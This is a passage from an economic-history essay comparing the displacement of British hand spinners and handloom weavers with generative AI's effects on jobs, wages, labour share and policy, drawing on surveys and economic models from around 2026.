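Others draw broader comfort from the past. Schlott (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that technology has historically made lives better. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) points to American farming, which employed 41% of workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* reports a talk in which the economist Erik Hurst traced worries about machines from 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine, to John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign.

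Over a century or more, the optimists are clearly right about averages. Quartz writes that displaced farm workers "and their descendants" moved into other jobs, but it matters whether the workers themselves moved or only their descendants did. A woman who lost her spinning work in 1800 gained nothing from her great-grandson's wage. The list of old fears is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the spinners who feared the machines in the 1770s were right about their own work.

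### Mass job loss as a precedent

Schneider calls the hand spinners "a cautionary tale for the future of employment" and objects to commentators on AI who describe past disruptions as minor and short. The Economist writes that new technologies have never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. Both can be right only if Schneider and The Economist mean different things by being out of work.

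The evidence on hand spinning favours Schneider's view that a very large loss of work happened, though it remains uncertain how much of the later shortage of work the machines caused. The Economist's statement that unemployment generally remained modest cannot refute Schneider's view, because Britain had no national unemployment statistics, and a count of the unemployed would have missed women who lost only part of their work.

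It is hard to base a forecast on this case. Schneider considers it unusual in its scale. His research with Jonathan Jayes found other notable cases of machines replacing jobs, some of which led to long-term unemployment. These cases show that mass displacement is possible, but they can't be used to estimate its probability, because historians tend to study the technologies that caused the most trouble.

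The forecasts that now get the most attention also go well beyond what happened to the spinners. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. A report from the office of US senator Bernie Sanders said AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The spinners' 8% share of the population would be about 27 million people in today's US, and hand spinning took several decades to disappear. Because the British case contains no losses as large and fast as those forecast, people who expect them have to argue from what AI can do.

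### Whether resistance can stop a technology

Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) makes a political forecast as well as an economic one. Frey argues that people resist technologies that replace workers, but not those that make workers more useful. In this account, rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked worker-replacing machines because they feared unrest, which helped to keep their countries poor. Britain escaped this trap because its government sided with the manufacturers. Frey worries that people who lose out to AI might succeed where the Luddites failed, because they can vote.

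*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, draws the opposite forecast from the same events. It estimates that the active Luddites numbered in the low thousands at most, in a textile industry of up to a million people, and says the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. It argues that they lost mainly because far more people gained from cheap cloth. It expects junior lawyers to lose a similar argument, because most people would like lower legal fees. But it accepts that AI threatens professionals with much more political influence than the Luddites had, and that a more disruptive technology will meet more opposition.

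The gains from cheap cloth were probably too small to explain the Luddites' defeat. On Crafts's figures, average purchasing power rose by only 2% between 1800 and 1820, and clothing was a small part of what workers spent. Soldiers, harsh laws and workers' lack of the vote seem more likely reasons. This supports Frey's point that democracy could change the outcome, though it does not show that voters would block AI.

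The evidence that resistance kept machines out for long is weak. Elizabeth I declined to patent a knitting machine, but it spread anyway, and by 1811 it was an old technology that many Luddites were breaking. Although crowds destroyed power looms in Lancashire in 1826, Britain had at least 100,000 of them by 1833. The strongest evidence for Frey's view was Caprettini and Voth's finding that new technology spread more slowly in places that had seen the Swing riots, but they left it out of their 2020 article. American cities switched to dial telephones in the 1920s even though telephone operators could vote.

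Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that the Luddites objected to who controlled the new technology, and that people should likewise object to who controls AI. This fits the Midlands knitters, whose quarrel was with particular employers. The article's claim that the Luddites smashed industrial weaving machines fits the history less well, because the best-known attacks were on old knitting frames.

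### Policies argued from the history

Retraining is the most common proposal, and Acemoglu and Johnson support it. British evidence suggests that it would have done little for weavers around 1820, when factory weaving had jobs for fewer than one in twenty of them. Modern trials also suggest that retraining depends on available jobs. According to MDRC's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption*, programmes that trained people for industries that were already hiring raised earnings by 11% to 40%. One of them, Project QUEST, trained people for health care jobs and still raised their earnings by more than $5,000 a year nine years after they enrolled. In Davidson's *What the Industrial Revolution can teach us about today's technological revolution* (2024), Schneider adds that someone has to predict correctly which job to train for.

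Tawil recommends trying out wage insurance, in which the government pays a displaced worker part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one. It suits cases like the Swedish ironworkers, who moved into occupations paying about 10% less. But most weavers kept weaving as their pay fell, so a scheme that starts when someone changes jobs would have paid them nothing. Insuring their earnings even without a job change would have covered them. Replacing half the fall from 240 to 99 pence a week for the 184,000 weavers of 1806 would have cost about £2.8 million a year, a little over 1% of Deane and Cole's estimate of national income in 1801. These payments might also have kept people in an overcrowded trade.

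Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that companies charge for. The idea has no historical test, because Parliament never adopted the 1780 proposal to tax spinning machines. The tax would also do little to protect jobs directly, because it would apply only to final consumers, and a firm that used AI to replace its clerks would pay nothing. The British equivalent would have been a tax on yarn sold to households but not on yarn sold to weavers. The stronger reason for the tax is that governments now depend on taxing wages, which was not true of Britain in 1800.

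*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, argues that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position. The argument is based on recent US wages, which the institute thinks policy decisions have held down far more than technology has. The British evidence partly supports this argument. Laws limited working hours and child labour, which individual workers could not do on their own, but strikes in 1808 and 1818 failed to stop the fall in weavers' pay.

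Korinek, an economist of AI at the University of Virginia, suggests in Knowable Magazine that societies may eventually need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The nearest British precedent was poor relief, which parishes paid locally. Allen thinks it slowed migration by helping men stay in the countryside. A national payment would avoid that problem because people could keep receiving it when they moved. Britain never tried one, so we can't learn from this history how people would have used it.

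Of Tawil's recommendations, collecting better data has the firmest historical support. In December 1837, a Manchester MP used a count of unemployed families to answer another MP's survey of weavers who had work but could barely eat. To find out early whether AI was impoverishing people who still had work in a trade, a government would need to track the same people's pay and hours over several years.

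## How does AI resemble textile machinery, and how does it differ?

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, has reached American workplaces much faster than the power loom reached British weavers, and it is spreading through most occupations at once. So far it does only a small part of the work in most of them, and most employers report no effect on jobs. The strongest evidence of harm concerns people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do much of the work. American workers' share of national income has fallen to about its 1929 level, but most of that fall happened before firms used AI widely.

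### Speed

Edmund Cartwright built a power loom in the mid-1780s, but mills could not run one at a profit until William Horrocks's version of 1803. Thirty years later, Britain still had almost three handloom weavers for every factory weaver. By 1850 it had 250,000 cotton power looms, according to Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom*, and engineers were still improving them. Allen estimates that the loom's effective speed rose from 35 passes of the shuttle a minute in 1803 to about 200 in 1860.

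In the third quarter of 2024, 33% of employed American adults under 65 used generative AI for their jobs, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By the second quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share was 45%.

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare the speed of AI adoption with that of earlier technologies, counting from the first usable product. Seven years after the first mass-market personal computers of 1977, 25% of American workers used a computer at work, and 46% did after sixteen years. The internet reached 42% in about six years. They count AI from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which makes its adoption about as fast as the internet's. Counting from ChatGPT would make it faster.

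Cost is one reason for the difference from weaving. In Allen's calculations, the smallest efficient weaving mill held 100 looms and cost about £4,500. Just over a third of that went on the looms, and most of the rest went on the building, the steam engine and other machinery. An office worker who already has a computer needs only an account to use AI, because AI companies pay for the data centres.

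People who use AI have not necessarily lost any work to it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, AI was assisting with 6.3% of US work hours, and workers thought it saved them 2.2% of their hours. In 1813, ten years after Horrocks's patent, power looms could make at most 4% as much cloth as the hand weavers. By this rough comparison AI is at an early stage, although the AI figure covers the whole economy and the loom figure only one trade.

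Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. A Federal Reserve (2026) note gives 18% of US firms in December 2025 from one survey and 78% in November from another. The first survey, from the Census Bureau, counts every firm equally, while the second gives more weight to firms with more employees. Suppose nine firms have two employees each and a tenth has 182. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does, even if most of them never use it themselves.

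Weighting explains only part of the difference between the surveys. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment and got 32%, so the surveys must also differ in what they ask or whom they reach. The unweighted Census figure had risen to 24% by October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that it was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

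AI is also spreading unevenly between countries, as the power loom did. Ulster's linen manufacturers waited for wages to rise before buying power looms. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in AI use between the United States and Europe. Differences in workers and firms explain an important part of these gaps, and adoption is closely linked to whether employers encourage it.

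### Breadth

British machines took over one stage of one industry at a time. This hurt workers in that stage but could help those in the next, as when cheap yarn created a boom in weaving. Even at its height in 1811–1813, the cotton industry produced only 7–8% of GDP.

AI is useful in many kinds of work at once. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly 14,000 workers said which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. Use was highest among computer scientists, at 87%, and very low among animal caretakers, at 5%.

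AI use is also shallow. Only 40% of occupations had at least half of their workers using AI, and fewer than 3% of tasks had at least half of the people doing them using AI for that task. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly everyone uses it, but for different parts of the job. Rules and the consequences of mistakes limit its use. Based on measures of what AI can do, 61% of medical secretaries were expected to use it, but only 17% did.

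Spinning machines made hand spinning nearly worthless as an occupation within a few decades. AI currently does small parts of the work in many occupations, so workers may lose hours, pay or chances of promotion while keeping the same job titles. If AI improves enough to do most of the work in many of these jobs, a displaced bookkeeper may find similar office jobs shrinking too. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. That is more than twice the share of the British population that spun for pay around 1770, though having half your tasks affected by AI is much less serious than losing your work.

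### Jobs for displaced workers

Some people who lost spinning work took up handloom weaving, and railways and factories later employed many others. When dial telephones replaced American operators, young women found jobs in offices and restaurants. Offices have long employed people whom machines displaced elsewhere, but office work is where AI is most useful.

Yilei Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps, differ from earlier machines because they threaten the work of planning, scheduling and negotiating. In his account, mechanisation and later automation left that work to people, and it gave jobs to workers whom each wave displaced. The argument is plausible for twentieth-century office workers, but it fits the hand spinners badly, since few of them became planners. Zhang also cites a 2025 survey of AI agents in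 industry, in which only 9.1% of the systems came with evidence from actual deployment.

Hands-on work is the most obvious alternative for people who lose office jobs. Workers in the St. Louis Fed survey reported no AI use for driving trucks, presenting menus to customers or collecting specimens from patients. But people who move from office jobs may need training for such work, earn less in it, and have to compete with others making the same move.

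New kinds of work may also appear, but slowly. According to Esposito and Zhang, David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles had not existed in 1940, 78 years earlier. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and those added during the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000. At those rates, it would take between 9 and 26 years for a tenth of the workforce to hold new titles. The rates are uncertain, because another researcher, using different lists of titles, found more new work in the 1980s than in the 1990s.

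There are some early signs of new work. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks jobs through online profiles, found that the number of people in AI-related roles grew by 19% between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3% in all other roles. Two 2026 studies that Esposito and Zhang describe found that people started 10% to 20% more firms in industries where AI can help most with starting one. Many new firms have no employees, though, and these increases do not yet show up in payrolls.

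### Computing power as scarce capital

In Allen's model, wages lagged because Britain had too few machines and buildings for its increasingly productive workers. A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect today. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP, according to TechInformed. By comparison, total British investment took about seventy years to rise from 6% to 11% of GDP.

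Electricity may limit AI's growth more than money does. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. In west London, where data centres took up much of the grid's capacity, some housing developers learned that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. British industry needed more housing for its workers during the Industrial Revolution, whereas data centres can delay new housing by competing with it for power.

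AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much faster. Allen assumes that Britain lost 2.4% of its capital each year, while *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) assumes 12% for AI capital. At those rates, 78% of a year's British investment would remain after ten years, compared with 28% of a year's AI investment. Because much of the spending on AI replaces old chips, a shortage of computing power could last even while companies invest heavily.

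However, ending the shortage might not help workers as it did in Allen's account. More housing and machinery made British workers scarcer relative to capital, which raised their pay. But more computing power also lets AI do more of the work that people do.

### Prices

Cheaper cotton did little to lower British workers' cost of living, because they spent only about 8% of their income on clothing. AI could affect a larger part of household spending if it lowered the price of education, legal help or medical advice. If a family spent 10% of its budget on such services and their price fell by 30%, its cost of living would fall by 3%.

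Firms have probably not yet passed savings from AI on to customers on any scale. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years, so few firms can have had large savings to pass on.

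AI might also raise electricity bills. Marciniak cites a study for Virginia's legislature estimating that rising electricity demand, driven mainly by data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs. That is 0.2% to 0.6% of spending for a family spending $70,000 a year, so a modest fall in the price of services would outweigh it. The study also found that Virginia's data centres were then paying the full cost of serving them.

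### Votes, benefits and pensions

Nearly all adult citizens of rich democracies can now vote, and they can legally form unions, unlike most British workers in the 1810s. Kishtainy notes that governments also have policy tools that did not exist in the early nineteenth century, but thinks governments are largely letting corporations decide the direction of AI.

A handloom weaver who could not earn a living had only family, charity or the parish to turn to. An American who loses a job today can usually claim unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and can draw a reduced public pension from age 62. These protections work best for people who lose a job outright, and most handloom weavers did not.

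Freelancers, though a small part of the workforce, are probably the closest modern equivalent of the weavers. Like the weavers, they are paid by the piece and supply their own equipment, and American freelancers generally cannot claim unemployment benefit. Marciniak summarises a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI got less work and earned less after ChatGPT and two image generators appeared, and that a strong record did not protect them.

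### US productivity and pay

In the United States, output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is several times the rate at which British output per worker grew between 1800 and 1830, but AI probably accounts for little of it. The share of their work hours that people said AI saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in under two years, or about a third of a percentage point a year. If workers had used all of the saved time to produce more, AI would explain about a sixth of the productivity growth, and less if they spent some of that time on other things. This estimate leaves out AI systems that run without a worker.

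Employees received 49.6% of US gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The annual share was 49.5% in 1929 and 50.9% in 1930, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. If the share for all of 2026 is below half, it will be the first such year since 1929.

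Most of the decline happened before AI was in wide use. A February 2026 Fortune article puts the share at 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. More than three quarters of the fall since 1980 had therefore happened by autumn 2025, when only about 10% of US firms were using AI to produce goods or services. GDN Online reports that a separate official measure also reached a record low in 2026, and lists weaker unions and globalisation among the long-running causes. The latest year's drop of 1.8 points is unusually large, but its size is less certain than the long decline because the government revises these figures.

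Economists disagree about AI's part in the recent fall. In S&P Global (2026), some blame AI, arguing that companies are spending on data centres instead of workers and hiring fewer people. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune in September that the productivity gains behind the falling share largely came before the AI boom. Neither side estimates the size of AI's effect.

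ITIF makes a different objection, that a smaller share of income for pay does not automatically mean a larger share for profits. This is true in principle, because gross domestic income also includes items such as depreciation, which rises when chips age quickly. But between 1980 and 2025, profits rose from 6% to nearly 12% of income while pay fell by 6.6 percentage points, so over the long run most of the share workers lost went to profits.

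The American decline since 1980 is about as large as the one Allen estimated for Britain, and it took about as long. Pay has also done poorly recently. Compensation rose by 2.6% in the second quarter of 2026, which Daco described as flat or slightly falling after inflation. This resembles Engels' pause, but higher oil prices caused much of the inflation, and this evidence does not show that AI raised them.

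### Customer support and young workers

Customer support is a likely place for AI to replace people. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. At that rate, firms could solve the same number of problems in 13% fewer hours. But they could also use the time to help more customers, and the researchers warned that results from one company cannot show how AI affects employment as a whole.

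The best evidence that AI affects jobs concerns young people. As Esposito and Zhang report, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The losses were concentrated where AI did the work rather than helping people do it. Revelio Labs, using a similar method on other data, put the gap in August 2026 at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages.

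The 16% fall is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment in less exposed occupations grew by 5%, employment in the exposed ones fell by 12%. If it grew by 19%, employment in the exposed ones did not fall.

Some of the gap probably has other causes. Payrolls in computer systems design, the industry most exposed to language models, peaked in late 2022, but in September 2023 only 3.7% of US firms were using AI to produce goods or services, so AI cannot explain much of the early decline. The difference between jobs that AI does and jobs that it assists is better evidence of AI's effect, because a general slump in technology companies would not obviously produce it.

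Broader surveys show much smaller effects. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 2.3% of US firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had increased their employment over six months, while 2.0% said it had reduced it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard used official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2% two years after workers adopted AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI across more of their business functions were more likely to report job cuts, but firms may buy AI because they already plan to cut staff.

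These findings can all be true. Young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and firms can hire fewer of them without dismissing anyone. English bootmaking changed in a similar way when young men stopped learning the hand trade, though many young people could take factory jobs instead. It is not yet clear where young Americans who would have become programmers or customer-support agents are going.

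Executives in the Yotzov survey expected larger changes over the next three years, with AI raising productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Employees in the same research expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Models of job losses before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, built a model to explain why a new technology might destroy jobs before it creates them. In their model, firms can immediately use AI to make existing products with fewer hours of work, but they need time to find more customers, and entrepreneurs need time to turn ideas into new products. Lost hours therefore appear in the statistics before new work does.

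One simulation combined a 50% improvement in how efficiently AI uses computing power with a 25% cut in part of the effort needed to start a new project.

| How the improvement arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after | Paid hours in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, and firms can expand immediately | 0.07% | 4.1 years | 0.27% higher |
| At once, but firms expand slowly | 4.58% | 3.0 years | 0.32% higher |
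| Over seven years, and firms expand slowly | 0.23% | 6.8 years | 0.32% higher |

Real wages fall by 9% at first in the second case, but by only 0.1% in the third. Hours recover sooner in the second case, partly because lower wages and cheaper production encourage firms to expand. For policy, the speed of adoption could matter more than the size of the eventual gain.

US payroll data up to early 2026 rule out a sudden shock like the one in the second row. The 0.23% fall in the third row would be too small to detect in these data, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge.

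The model's recovery is less certain than its initial loss. The model assumes that people always have to review AI's work, which guarantees some demand for labour. The recovery also depends on how people respond to higher incomes. If they choose more leisure, hours are still about 0.5% below the starting level after 15 years. Evidence from computing only partly supports the model. Firms that existed before 1977 lost more jobs in industries exposed to automation, and the estimate is fairly precise for the early 1980s. Newer firms seem to have added jobs in those industries later, but the margin of error is larger than the estimate.

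The model also has only one kind of worker, who can move from old work to new. It therefore leaves out the handloom weavers' main problem, which was that most of the new factory jobs went to other people.

### Models of rising wages and a falling labour share

In Yango's model, firms use ordinary capital, labour and AI capital. Workers could earn more while receiving a smaller share of national income, depending on how easily firms can substitute between labour and AI.

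The table shows the short-run effects of a 10% increase in AI capital, calculated from Yango's formulas. It assumes that AI initially receives a fifth of the combined income of labour and AI, so labour's share of national income starts at 53.6%.

| Elasticity between labour and AI | Output | Wage | Labour's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 1.3% | Up 3.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | Up 1.3% | Up 0.3% | 53.1% |
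| 5 | Up 1.3% | Down 0.3% | 52.7% |
| Perfect substitutes | Up 1.3% | Down 0.7% | 52.5% |

When the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is below 1, AI makes workers so useful that their share of income rises. Between 1 and about 3, wages rise but more slowly than output. Above about 3, wages fall.

Yango assumes an elasticity of 2 and calls this cautious, because most estimates for labour and capital in general lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and even high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates are based on buildings and older machinery, and AI may replace people much more easily. An economy can also move from one row to another as AI improves, so wages that rise in the early years may not keep rising.

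### AI that can do nearly all work

British wages eventually rose partly because machines could not do everything. People still had to weave after machines took over spinning, and they later had to build railways and repair engines. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, including any new tasks, wages could no longer rise for that reason. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter to McCulloch that if machines could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour, and nobody could consume anything without owning or hiring a machine.

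Automating nearly all work would affect wages very differently from automating all of it. In the task model, if the share of tasks people do falls from 60% to 10%, output per worker has to rise sixfold to keep the average wage from falling. A very productive AI might achieve that, and wages could even rise, because people would still be essential for the remaining tasks. If people do no task better or more cheaply than machines, they have to compete on price, and nobody would pay a person $30 for an hour's work that a machine does equally well for $4.

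AI of this kind would affect wages more like population growth than like a spinning machine. In Yango's limiting case, AI and labour are perfect substitutes. If an economy with no AI gets enough of it to match its entire workforce, and ordinary capital stays the same, output rises by 59%, wages fall by about 20%, and workers' share of income halves from 67% to 33.5%. If ordinary capital doubles too, output doubles and wages don't change, but workers' share still halves. Britain's fast-growing workforce also needed more capital to keep wages from falling, though its population never grew much faster than 1.5% a year, whereas the number of AI systems could grow far faster.

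Kishtainy doubts that such a takeover is close. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, which suggest that most of the conditions for it are far from met, and points out that machines would also have to cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. This is a reasonable argument about the next few years, since much of the economy is physical and AI so far helps mostly with work on screens. It is weaker about the long run, because it depends on how quickly robots improve. Customers might still prefer people for some work, such as childcare or live music, even if machines could do it, but nobody knows how many jobs that preference would support.

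If AI left employers with no need for workers, ownership of the machines would matter more than wages. Allen's household budgets suggest that British workers on average saved nothing, so they received none of the profits from the mills. Many workers now own some shares through pension funds, and voters could tax AI's owners and distribute the money. The Industrial Revolution offers no example of a country doing this on the necessary scale, because British employers still needed workers throughout.
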